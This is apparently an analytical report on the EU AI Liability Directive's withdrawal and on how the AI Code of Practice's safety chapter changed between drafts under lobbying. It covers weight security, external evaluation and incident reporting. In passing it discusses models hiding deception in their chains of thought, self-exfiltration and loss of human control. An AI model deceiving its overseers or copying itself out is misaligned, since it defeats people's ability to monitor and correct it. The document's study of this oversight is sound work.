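Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) describes two forms of help that the directive offered claimants. A court could order a company to hand over technical documentation if the claim was plausible, even before the claimant had sued. The court could also presume part of the causal link. Suppose a company trained credit-scoring software on poor data, in breach of the AI Act, and the software wrongly rejected a loan application. Once the applicant had proved the breach and shown that the rejection caused a loss, the court could presume that the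 breach had led to the rejection. The company could then try to prove otherwise.

Another law, the revised Product Liability Directive, already made producers liable for defective software without proof of fault. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses such as the one in this example. Opponents of the AI Liability Directive thought the overlap between the two laws made it unnecessary, while supporters pointed to the gaps in the existing law's coverage.

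The directive would not have changed the systemic-risk duties, and its disclosure rules concerned high-risk AI systems. In September 2024, a study for the European Parliament proposed extending the directive to general-purpose AI, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. That extension could have affected frontier developers. It might have mattered for safety because private lawsuits do not depend on the Commission's willingness to act and are harder for a foreign government to stop with a tariff threat. But it was only a recommendation, and the directive itself was already at risk of failing.

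### European opposition to the directive

According to Linklaters' *EU AI Liability Directive on hold*, several governments had doubts about the directive by mid-2024, and the incoming Hungarian presidency of the Council thought a common position unlikely in the near term. The governments' written comments, collected in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), show that they disagreed about what was wrong. Czechia wrote that it was hard to judge whether the rules were necessary without experience of such cases. Denmark wanted to limit them to high-risk systems, while Belgium thought they were too complicated for victims and should also cover cases in which a person had followed an AI system's bad advice.

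By October 2024, France was leading a group of states that questioned whether the EU needed the AI Liability Directive (Bertuzzi, *France leads charge in effort to torpedo EU’s AI Liability Directive*, 2024). In November, DigitalEurope called the directive "simply not needed" (*Statement on the AI Liability Directive*, 2024).

Members of the European Parliament were also divided over the AI liability directive, which the internal market committee debated on 28 January, two weeks before Vance's speech. Conservative, right-wing and liberal members attacked it, while Social Democrats and the radical left supported it, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. Axel Voss, the German centre-right member in charge of the directive, argued that one law would be simpler for companies than 27 national ones. He also said he would consider dropping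 the directive if it added no value.

American business also wanted the directive withdrawn, and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham EU) called for this in its *Joint statement* (2025) on the day of that debate. Other signatories of the joint statement published by MedTech Europe included technology associations with large American members, but also European federations of pharmaceutical and engineering companies and business groups from Czechia and Poland.

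### Whether Washington caused the withdrawal

The Commission listed the directive for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme, published on the evening of 11 February, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes to withdraw its proposal for an AI Liability Directive*. The Commission said it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The programme also dropped several other proposals, including a long-delayed privacy regulation. The Commission would hardly have assembled such a list in the few hours after Vance's speech, so the speech almost certainly did not cause the withdrawal. The timing is weaker evidence against an effect from American pressure before the summit.

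Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, denied that pressure from Trump had played a part in the withdrawal. She told the Financial Times that the purpose was to make Europe more competitive by cutting bureaucracy, according to Kowatek's *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump*. A week after the announcement, a Commission official told members of Parliament that the withdrawal was mainly due to the difficulties of the file, Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports. The Commission would have had an obvious reason to deny American influence even if it had existed, so its statements are weak evidence, much weaker than the records of opposition from 2024.

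Critics still had a reasonable case. The Commission had updated the proposal as recently as July 2024 to match the AI Act, and Poland, which held the Council presidency in early 2025, wanted to continue work on it. Voss asked why the Commission had reversed course so suddenly and suspected pressure from industry lobbyists and Big Tech, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. Sifted reports that he also predicted a "Wild West" in which large companies would cope with 27 liability systems more easily than European start-ups. But his accusation was about company lobbying, and both European and American companies lobbied against the directive.

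Later votes suggest that the Commission had judged the directive's prospects correctly. In May 2025 the internal market committee rejected the text by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*. In December the legal affairs committee voted by a large majority not to challenge the withdrawal, though Bertuzzi (2025), in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, notes that some progressive members dropped their opposition to protect another lawsuit. Verfassungsblog says American opposition "may have influenced" the Commission, but that the directive's prospects were already poor before the summit. On this evidence, American pressure may have made an unpopular proposal slightly easier to abandon, but France had done more to stop it.

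### The weeks after the summit

The EU did not change the law for developers of frontier models between January and March 2025. Article 55, the compute threshold and the August 2025 start date for the duties all stayed the same. However, officials and lobbyists changed what they talked about. In a commentary by Richards (2025), the US Chamber of Commerce welcomed Vance's speech as a needed move away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Policy Pivot* describes how Virkkunen spent part of February answering questions about whether Europe was backing down.

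In the interview in which she denied American influence, Virkkunen also said that the coming Code of Practice would not add to companies' reporting obligations, according to Dataconomy's *Europe dials back AI rules and officials deny US influence* (2025). Her promise did not remove frontier developers' existing duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents, but it signalled to the experts writing the Code that the Commission did not want them to ask for much more.

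The argument soon moved to the Code, which was still being drafted. In late March, after the third draft was published, lawmakers who had helped write the AI Act warned the Commission not to weaken the rules under pressure from Trump and US technology companies, according to *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025). The US government did not send written objections to the Code until April.

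## How the safety and security chapter changed over four drafts

The AI Office chose thirteen independent experts to write the Code of Practice, and nine of them wrote its safety and security chapter. They published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025.

The first two drafts appeared under Biden, and comments on the second closed on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office. The third came out in March, four weeks after Vance's speech in Paris but before the US government sent its written objections in April. Only the changes made between the third draft and the fourth, in July, could be a response to those objections.

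### What providers disliked about the first draft

The first draft required continuous risk assessment, "best-in-class" evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The experts explained most of their next changes themselves. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024), in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, added boxes after many of the commitments to describe the feedback and their response to it. They relaxed four requirements:

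- The November text required a Model Report to match the documents a company had used for its own release decision. Some respondents warned that legal departments would then restrict what staff could research, and the experts asked only for the company's reasoning.
- Providers feared that sending a Model Report to the AI Office would amount to asking for permission to release the model. The experts clarified that the report was due at release, not before.
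- Providers said that publishing Model Reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The experts allowed companies to remove sensitive commercial information, or to publish the shorter "system cards" that many already issued.
- Providers called mandatory external assessment unnecessary and onerous, while other participants wanted it to be stricter. The experts limited it to defined cases.

The boxes do not name the providers, some of which were probably American. This may therefore have been the result of company lobbying, but the Trump administration could not have caused it.

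The second draft was also stricter than the first in some respects. Respondents had asked for more concrete rules on protecting models from theft, so the experts named a specific level of security, which they expected to be controversial.

### The clauses side by side

The table compares the main clauses of the last three texts. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert et al., 2025) separated its commitments from the more detailed measures that explained them, and the March column gives the commitments. A change counts as "softer" if it reduces what a company must do.

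| Subject | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk commitments | 19 | 16 | 10 | Mostly moved |
| Performance indicators | Proposed numerical targets | None | None | Softer |
| Risks every company must assess | Five | Those significant enough to warrant it | Four, plus others the company identifies | Softer on discrimination, otherwise unchanged |
| Decision to release | Company states when it would not proceed | Risk analysis informs the decision | Company proceeds only if it judges the risks acceptable | Stricter |
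| Security against theft | RAND SL3 | At least RAND SL3 or equivalent | Company's own goal, covering certain attackers | Softer |
| External evaluation before release | For some risks, in defined cases | Independent risk assessment unless the model is sufficiently safe | Independent model evaluation, with two exceptions | Stricter than December, narrower than March |
| Outside researchers' access after release | Access to the released model | Company facilitates exploratory assessment | Also chains of thought and a version with few safeguards | Stricter |
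| Model Report | Due by release | One for each model | Due by release, or up to 15 business days later | Softer |
| Serious incidents | No fixed deadlines | Without undue delay, as detailed in the measures | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Stricter than December |
| Adequacy of the Framework | Assessed at least every six months | Separate commitment | Assessed at least every 12 months, in Measure 1.3 | Moved and softer |
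| Whistleblowers | Separate commitment | Separate commitment not to retaliate | Example in Measure 8.3 | Moved and softer |
| Publication | Framework and Model Reports, or similar documents | Information needed to assess and mitigate risk | Summaries, where needed for the same purpose | Softer |

The number of commitments fell from 16 to 10, mostly through rearrangement. The duty to assess risks throughout a model's life became Measure 1.2, and the adequacy assessment became Measure 1.3. External evaluation moved to Measure 3.5 and an appendix, and protection from retaliation moved to Measure 8.3. The commitment on notifications was split between the measures on Frameworks and Model Reports, and documentation and publication were combined in a single commitment. These changes account for the full reduction of six. Whether each clause became weaker depends on its new wording.

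The final text dropped some duties that were in the March draft. Under that draft, companies committed to clarify how they applied the Code if the AI Office asked, in interviews if necessary. The final text only commits them to keep certain information and supply it on request. It also has no separate commitment to notify the AI Office that a model has reached the systemic-risk class, but this makes little difference because Article 52 of the Act already requires that notification.

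### The performance indicators

The second draft proposed numerical indicators for many of its commitments. It suggested that 80% of the evaluations a company relied on for its highest risk tier should be state of the art. For the highest risks, it suggested that a company spend 75% as many engineering hours on elicitation (drawing out everything a model can do) as on its largest internal project unrelated to safety. It also suggested that large companies spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety research.

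The experts called the indicators preliminary. In March they dropped all of them, warned readers not to expect any in the final Code, and said they had strengthened the reporting commitments instead. Several indicators would have been poor measures of safety. A company could have met a target for hours spent by doing mediocre work, and one indicator measured only the share of commitments for which the company had a written procedure. Dropping the indicators still made the Code softer, because a regulator with few technical staff can check a number without first settling what "state of the art" means.

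The final text kept some figures in another form. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations and requires a Model Report to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples let the AI Office check whether a model scored low because it could not do a task or because it refused to.

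### Which risks a company must assess

The second draft listed five risks that every signatory had to assess: cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; and loss of human oversight. The final text drops discrimination from the compulsory list and keeps the other four.

The final Code still mentions discrimination. Companies must list further risks that their model could create, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, public mental health, child sexual abuse material and threats to democratic processes. They then decide which of these risks are systemic. If a company concludes that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk, it has no further duty to assess it under this chapter.

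The legal argument for the change is that a systemic risk has to come from the capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas a weak model can discriminate as easily as a strong one. Even so, people mainly worried about fundamental rights got a weaker Code.

The definitions of the four remaining risks became slightly broader. The entry on weapons now also covers accidents, and loss of control covers a model that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down. The revision kept the requirement for companies to test whether their models could help with biological weapons.

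### Security against theft, clause by clause

An AI company's most valuable file contains the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's knowledge or safeguards. Article 55 requires "adequate" cybersecurity but does not specify which attackers the company must be able to keep out.

The drafts used a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each designed to stop more capable attackers than the one before. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professionals looking for an easy target, and SL3 organised criminal groups and hostile insiders. SL4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and SL5 their top-priority operations.

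The clause changed as follows:

1. In December, signatories would protect their weights against "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors", including insiders, in line with SL3. If they expected attacks by states, the text encouraged them to work towards SL4 or higher.
2. In March, SL3 "or equivalent" was explicitly a minimum. Companies would also pursue higher levels, under conditions set out in the measures.
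3. In July, Measure 6.1 asked each company to define its own "Security Goal", naming the attackers that its defences should stop. RAND's levels disappeared from the commitment.

The SL3 minimum was therefore already in the December draft and survived the third. The experts removed it between March and July.

Measure 6.1 limits the security goal a company can choose. The goal must cover non-state attackers from outside, hostile insiders and any other attackers the company expects. The glossary describes the outside attacker as a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals that spends several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group already has major hacking infrastructure but has no access to the company at the start. A company that aimed to keep out only amateurs would therefore break the Code. The glossary's description is very close to RAND's description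 of the attackers that SL3 should stop.

Samwald and colleagues changed how a company shows that its defences are good enough. RAND describes defences that it considers sufficient for each level, so the AI Office could have compared a company's defences with an outside benchmark. Appendix 4 replaced this benchmark with a list of measures, including multi-factor authentication, encrypted storage of weights, a register of every copy, background checks, sandboxes to stop a model copying itself out, and teams that attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses.

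The March draft required companies to reach SL3 using confidential computing, which keeps the weights protected inside the chip while a model runs, or to show that they had reached the equivalent without it. Appendix 4 of the July version requires confidential computing only "as appropriate". A company may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and it may introduce its defences in stages as the model becomes more capable. It must explain any replacement in its Model Report, along with how far its security follows guidance such as RAND's. The AI Office can reject the explanation, but it has to make the technical argument itself.

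The change matters more for attacks by states. The March text named SL4 and SL5 as higher goals. The final text requires protection against states only if the company expects them to attack, and it sets no level for that protection. A leading developer could hardly claim that no state wants its model, but it could claim that modest defences against states are appropriate.

The final text also reduced the security obligations in three smaller ways. The March draft covered unreleased training methods, data and code as well as the weights, while Appendix 4 concentrates on the weights. A thief who learned how a company trained its model could build a similar one without the weights. The December draft required frequent security reviews by an accredited outsider, whereas the July text requires outside reviews only if the company's own expertise is inadequate. Finally, the July text exempts any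 model less capable than one whose weights are free to download. That exemption is reasonable, because a criminal would gain little by stealing such a model, and it does not help the companies at the frontier.

Overall, the clause became less strict. Companies still have to defend themselves against roughly the same criminals, but they have more freedom in how they do it, and they have to do less to defend against states.

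### External evaluation and "similarly safe" models

The Code brought back outside testing, which the negotiators had left out of the Act.

In the second draft, a company needed an external assessor before release only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess a particular risk itself. By March, independent assessment had become the default for any model that did not count as sufficiently safe. The final text keeps this default but calls for external model evaluations instead of full external risk assessments. The outside evaluators test what the model can do, while the company estimates how likely harm is and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

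The final text has two exceptions. The first applies if a company looks for a qualified evaluator early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and still cannot appoint one. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Since there are few qualified evaluators, companies may use this exception often, especially for risks that take rare expertise to evaluate.

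The second exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model, called the safe reference model, must be either one released before the chapter's publication or one that has gone through the Code's full risk assessment and has a Model Report with the AI Office. The company must also know enough about it to make the comparison, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to pass three tests for the risk in question:

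- The company can foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause this harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

A company releasing a cheaper version of an existing model could pass all three and skip external evaluation. A model that is clearly better at finding software vulnerabilities would fail on cyber attacks, even if it passed on biological weapons. The exception therefore shouldn't cover a frontier model in any area where it makes a real advance.

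Its weakness is that small increases in capability can add up. A company could release model B, slightly more capable than reference model A, without external evaluation. Once B has been through the company's own full assessment, it can become the reference for a slightly more capable model C. After several such steps, the latest model could be far more dangerous than the last one that outsiders tested. The text requires companies to include a safety margin and to reconsider a reference model if they learn it is unsafe, but it does not limit the number of steps.

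The exception also means that, for a similarly safe model, a company need not publish a summary of the Model Report or give outside researchers special access after release. If the model is similarly safe for every risk the company has identified, the company need not update the report every six months either. A generous reading of "similarly safe" would therefore weaken much of the chapter.

### What outside researchers can see after release

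A released model usually refuses dangerous requests, so a researcher who asks it for help with a cyber attack may not learn what it could do for someone who got around its safeguards. Many models also work through a problem in a chain of thought, a written record of their intermediate steps. The company may hide this record from users, and it can contain signs of deception that do not appear in the final answer.

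The second draft called for developers of closed models to provide secure access to their released models, with protection for researchers who followed agreed rules. It also called for companies to "work towards" deeper access for evaluators. Measure 3.5 of the final text goes further. A company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of its model, to the chains of thought, if any, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards.

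Companies choose the evaluators but must publish the criteria they use. They may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, or take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. In December, an indicator suggested allowing researchers to publish their findings after 60 days. The final text lets a company delay publication for at most 30 business days, about six weeks, unless publishing earlier would be exceptionally dangerous.

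This change is one of the clearest gains in the final text. A company wanting less scrutiny would probably not have asked for it, though the gain depends on how many evaluators a company considers "adequate".

### Model Reports and publication

The second draft made a Model Report due by the day of release and encouraged companies to send it two weeks earlier. The final text drops that encouragement. It also lets a company send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim version without delay.

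The interim version has to explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and whether the model changes the wider risk landscape, but it can leave out the evaluation results and the details of the safeguards. Millions of people could be using a model for up to three weeks while the AI Office has only the company's conclusions without the evidence behind them. This is clearly softer, although the Act never gave the AI Office the power to approve models before release.

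The full report must set out all relevant evaluation results, compare the risks with and without safeguards, and state the conditions under which the company's case for releasing the model would no longer hold. It must also describe in general terms how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. Companies may black out parts of the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it.

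The final version requires a company to send the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. The second draft required companies to reassess deployed models every six months, and its wording was not limited to the most capable models, but it did not require them to send the AI Office a new report each time.

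The Code's publication requirements became weaker with each draft. In November the experts asked companies to publish their Model Reports. In December they accepted system cards instead and suggested publishing them five days after release. By March, companies only had to publish information when necessary to assess and reduce risks. The final text keeps this condition, requires only summaries, and sets no publication date.

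Outsiders see only summaries and can check little, so the Code relies heavily on AI Office staff to read the full reports and notice what is missing.

### Incident deadlines

The second draft left companies to decide what "undue delay" meant according to how serious the incident was. The final text sets deadlines, which start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
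- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights.

The same deadlines apply if a company only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model led to the harm. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must keep the relevant documents for five years, compared with one year in the December draft.

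The text allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances", and a company that does not look for incidents may never become aware of them. But the company must monitor how people use its model, review sources such as media reports and incident databases, and make it easier for others to report problems. This clause is much stricter than it was in the second draft.

### Two common claims about what the experts removed

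One claim is that the final Code deleted protection for whistleblowers. Under the second draft, larger companies had to set up confidential whistleblowing channels and protect staff, as an existing EU directive requires. The third draft reduced this to promises not to retaliate against workers who gave the authorities information about systemic risks, and to tell workers every year about any AI Office mailbox for such reports.

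The promise now appears in Measure 8.3, which requires companies to promote a "healthy risk culture". The measure lists seven examples of how a company can show this, including telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating in any form against people who report risks to the authorities. The example on retaliation covers dismissal, demotion, legal action and a hostile working environment, but it is only an example, and a company could point to the others instead.

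Suppose an engineer in San Francisco tells the AI Office that her company's model is better at helping with a biological weapon than the Model Report claims, and the company fires her. Under the March draft, the company would have broken a commitment. Under the July text, firing her would be strong evidence of a poor risk culture, but the company could reply that its staff surveys and reporting channels showed a good one. The EU whistleblower directive still applies under Article 87 of the Act, but only to reports of infringements, and an engineer employed in California might find it hard to use. The protection became weaker, probably most of all for staff outside Europe, but the claim that it was deleted is wrong.

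Measure 1.3 still requires companies to assess whether their own Framework is adequate, contrary to the other claim, that this requirement was dropped. A company must check whether its procedures suit its current models and those it expects to develop over the next 12 months, and whether it has followed those procedures. It must record any failures to do so and the reasons for them, and plan how to correct problems that could recur.

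The second draft, published in December, required companies to assess their Framework at least every six months. The final text, published in July, extended this to 12 months, or less if the company has reason to think that the Framework no longer works, for example after a serious incident. The second draft also gave the AI Office access to each completed assessment within five business days. Under the final text, companies automatically send only the Framework and any updates, so the AI Office may have to ask for the assessment.

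### The decision to release a model

The rules on whether a company could go ahead with a risky model changed between drafts. In the second draft, a company had to describe in its Framework the conditions under which it would stop. In the third, it would use its risk analysis to "inform" the decision. The final text is firmer. Under Measure 4.2, a company may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must take whatever steps are necessary, which can mean restricting, withholding or recalling the model, and then assess the risks again.

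Each company decides how much risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must justify these tiers and add a safety margin in case its tests missed something. The December draft included the aim of putting tiers on a common scale "where possible", so that a "high" biological risk would mean the same thing at different companies. The final text drops this aim, and a company willing to accept more risk can set a higher limit if it can defend it.

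The experts also relaxed the checks before release. The December draft required companies to assess a model before starting its final training run and again before deploying it, even for internal use. It gave each two- to four-fold increase in effective computing power as an example of when to test during training. The final text requires a full assessment before the model goes on the market. Earlier in development, companies can use lighter tests at points they choose, unless the results or an incident require more.

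Internal use is therefore less closely supervised than in the December draft. A company could use a powerful new model for months to write code or help with AI research before it had to complete a full assessment. Risks must still be acceptable during this period, but the company would rely on lighter tests to judge whether they were. The company must describe such uses in its Model Report, but the AI Office normally receives the report only when the model goes on sale.

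### Weaker than the drafts, stronger than the Act

Critics, among them the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, regard the final chapter as a retreat. It is weaker than earlier drafts on publication, whistleblowing, the outside security benchmark and the use of models inside companies. But the experts did not remove the safety requirements, and the rules on the decision to release a model, access for outside evaluators and incident reporting are stricter than in the December draft. The final text leaves a company little room to release an untested frontier model.

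Providers made the opposite complaint, that the Code goes beyond the Act, as early as the first draft. They were right on some points, since Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, free access for researchers, published summaries or a company's development plans for the next six months. A company that objects to these additions can decline to sign. The providers' case is weaker for the rest of the chapter, which mostly defines terms that Article 55 leaves open. A five-day deadline, for example, is a way of defining "undue delay".

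Much of the content was also familiar to the leading developers. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft with the companies' public documents and collected passages relevant to each measure. A relevant passage does not prove that a company already did everything a measure required. But companies can change their voluntary safety policies whenever they want, and the Code limits that freedom even where it requires nothing new. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, defended rules at this level when the third draft appeared. She compared them to safety standards for a car engine, which protect the users of every vehicle built with it.

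The dates narrow down what pressure from the US government could have changed. The publication commitment was already weaker by December 2024, and the performance indicators and the broader whistleblower commitment were gone by March 2025, before the US government's letter. The SL3 minimum, the stand-alone promise not to retaliate and the separate commitment on adequacy disappeared between March and July, when the US government and the companies were both pressing the Commission.

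## The American government's letter of April 2025 and company lobbying over the code

In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the European Commission to object to the Code of Practice. The third draft was about a month old, and the experts were working on the final text. US companies had been lobbying over the Code since its first draft, and their papers are much more detailed than what is known about the letter.

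### The unpublished letter

The letter is not public, so all accounts of it come from journalists' sources. The news service MLex first reported the letter on 25 April. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) reported in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* that the US government sent it to the Commission and several European governments, and argued in it against adopting the Code in its current form.

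Bloomberg published its own account a day later. *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, by Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli, cites a person who said the letter called the Code excessively burdensome and raised concerns about the AI Act as a whole. The same person said the US government offered to make its technology experts available to EU officials who wanted clarification.

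Another version of the Bloomberg story, reprinted in The Star as *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, reports the most far-reaching demand, that the EU pause implementation of the entire Act unless it addressed the American concerns, but cites only one anonymous source for it. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* says the letter insisted that the EU withdraw the Code, but it relies on Bloomberg, whose sources spoke of opposition to the current draft. The difference matters because the Commission could have met an objection to the draft by editing it.

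None of these reports identifies a clause in the safety and security chapter that the US government wanted changed, so the letter, unlike the companies' papers, cannot be compared with the final text line by line.

The reports don't mention a tariff threat in the letter either, but Trump's February memorandum had already promised tariffs in response to unfair fines, so the Commission could see the risk without one. In the week of the Bloomberg report, the EU fined Apple and Meta a total of €700 million under its competition rules, and a spokesman for the White House's National Security Council called the fines "economic extortion".

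The letter's main requests failed. The Commission published the Code in July, and the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, as the Act required. If the letter had any immediate effect, it was therefore on the wording of the Code.

### The Commission's reply and the missed deadline

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed that the letter had arrived, and Agence Europe reported that the Commission would not back down on implementing the Code. But a week later the Commission missed the Act's 2 May deadline for the final text, which could look like a concession.

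An AI Office official gave a different reason for the delay, saying that the Commission had received several requests to keep the consultations open for longer (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*). The drafting was already behind schedule by then, since the third draft had come out nearly a month late. The letter may have made officials less eager to hurry, but the delay can be explained without American pressure.

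The same official had noticed no change in US companies' attitude to the Code since Trump took office and described them as "very proactive". The official had an interest in presenting the process as healthy. Still, the companies' main complaints in early 2025, about external assessment and the publication of sensitive information, were ones providers had already made about the first draft, while Biden was president.

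### Who could talk to the drafters

The AI Office appointed the thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs in September 2024. They led four working groups and collected comments through plenary meetings, workshops and written surveys. The Commission usually puts the number of participants at about 1,000. In a joint investigation, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and Germany's LobbyControl reported that more than 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest, but counted nearly 400 participating organisations.

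Corporate Europe Observatory's report *Coded for Privileged Access* came out on 30 April 2025. It describes separate workshops in which model providers met the code's chairs. The reported invitation list included fifteen US companies, nearly half of the total, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic. European developers such as Mistral were also on the list.

The other 350 or so organisations could not attend these workshops, and sources told the investigators that the AI Office never sent them the minutes, despite a commitment to do so. In the general meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or write in a chat, though they could react with emojis. Civil society groups got one workshop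 of their own, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the free expression group Article 19 recalled hearing there that only minor changes were still possible.

Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone could take part through the same channels. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which lists provider workshops among the ways of giving feedback.

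A better defence is that Article 56 gives providers a larger part in drawing up codes than it gives civil society. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Office included civil society groups when it did not have to. Google made the opposite complaint at a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Companies were outnumbered in the plenaries, but they could discuss the text directly with the people writing it.

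### How far the lobbying report can be trusted

The two groups based their investigation on interviews with insiders, some anonymous, and on lobby papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states. Both groups campaign against corporate influence, and some of their interviewees had grievances. The European Writers' Council, whose members object to AI companies training on their books, confirmed in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) that two of its officials had spoken to the investigators. The account of the meetings is nonetheless detailed, and Regnier's published reply did not dispute the details.

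The report is less convincing when it argues that lobbying caused particular changes. Its main example from the safety chapter is large-scale illegal discrimination, which the third draft removed from the list of risks that every company must assess. Google and Microsoft had asked for this in identical words, and the report concludes that they "got their way". But a joint paper by model providers, discussed below, refers to an open question about removing discrimination that appeared in the drafters' feedback form. The drafters were apparently already considering the change, so the companies may have encouraged it without causing it.

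The investigators also found that the consultants supporting the AI Office had ties to American companies. Wavestone, the lead contractor, had won a Microsoft partner award, and the think tank CEPS had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. According to the report's sources, the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Someone who summarises hundreds of comments can influence which ones the drafters notice, but the report gives no example of this. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that in June the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudswoman, who handles complaints about EU institutions.

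### What the companies asked for

The best evidence of the companies' demands comes from the German parliament's lobby register. The register's entry *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025) lists papers from Google's German subsidiary. On 15 January 2025, the last day for comments on the second draft, the subsidiary sent a 102-page document to the economy ministry. In February it sent shorter papers to the finance ministry, the digital ministry and members of parliament. Like the US Mission, Google was lobbying national governments as well as Brussels, and those governments would help judge, through the AI Board, whether the Code was adequate.

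One of the papers, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, is a seven-page joint statement by model providers. It is marked "confidential" and does not name the companies that endorsed it. It contains the request to remove discrimination from the compulsory risks, as well as phrases about copyright that the campaign groups found in papers by both Google and Microsoft. The two competitors may have used identical wording because they both drew on a shared text.

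The providers went through the safety and security commitments one by one. They said that requiring outside involvement in risk assessment would extend the Act, and they called unrestricted access for outside evaluators a "red line" because it could expose their models to theft. They wanted to delete the measures to protect stored model weights, arguing that existing law already protected intellectual property. If the cybersecurity commitment stayed, they wanted it to set goals without prescribing how to reach them.

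Google made several of the same points in its own name. In *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, it argued that mandatory third-party risk assessments would create bottlenecks and might expose trade secrets, and that the performance indicators "set perverse incentives". In a one-page German paper for members of parliament, *AI Act Code of Practice*, it claimed that the draft required outside risk assessments at every step of development. This was an exaggeration, since the second draft required an outside assessor only in defined cases.

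Another industry paper in the register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, does not name its author. It objected to fixed percentages of engineering hours and to giving outside evaluators computing budgets and engineering support. Instead of unrestricted access, it proposed existing methods such as bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws.

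Less is known about what the other large developers wanted from the safety chapter. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory. Microsoft's documented request concerned discrimination. OpenAI was on the list for the provider workshops, but no known paper sets out its specific demands on the chapter.

Trade associations mostly criticised the drafts in general terms. In December 2024 CCIA Europe (2024), whose members include large American technology companies, warned that the second draft would endanger trade secrets and the security of the models. In March its senior policy manager, Boniface de Champris, told Euronews (2025) that the third draft had made limited progress and still contained "burdensome external risk assessments".

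European associations also wanted a lighter Code. Twelve of them called the third draft "encouraging" but still insufficient, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The German internet association eco praised the draft's treatment of risks. *A CoP that works for Europe* (2025), an industry paper on the same draft, drew on the Draghi report to argue that Europe must not miss out on AI.

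### Which demands succeeded

The next table compares the main demands of early 2025 with the final text.

| Demand | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using performance indicators to prescribe methods | Google | Met by March, when the drafters dropped all the indicators |
| Remove discrimination from the compulsory risks | Joint paper, Google, Microsoft | Met in March |
| Publish less about models and their risks | Joint paper, Google | Mostly met in stages up to July |
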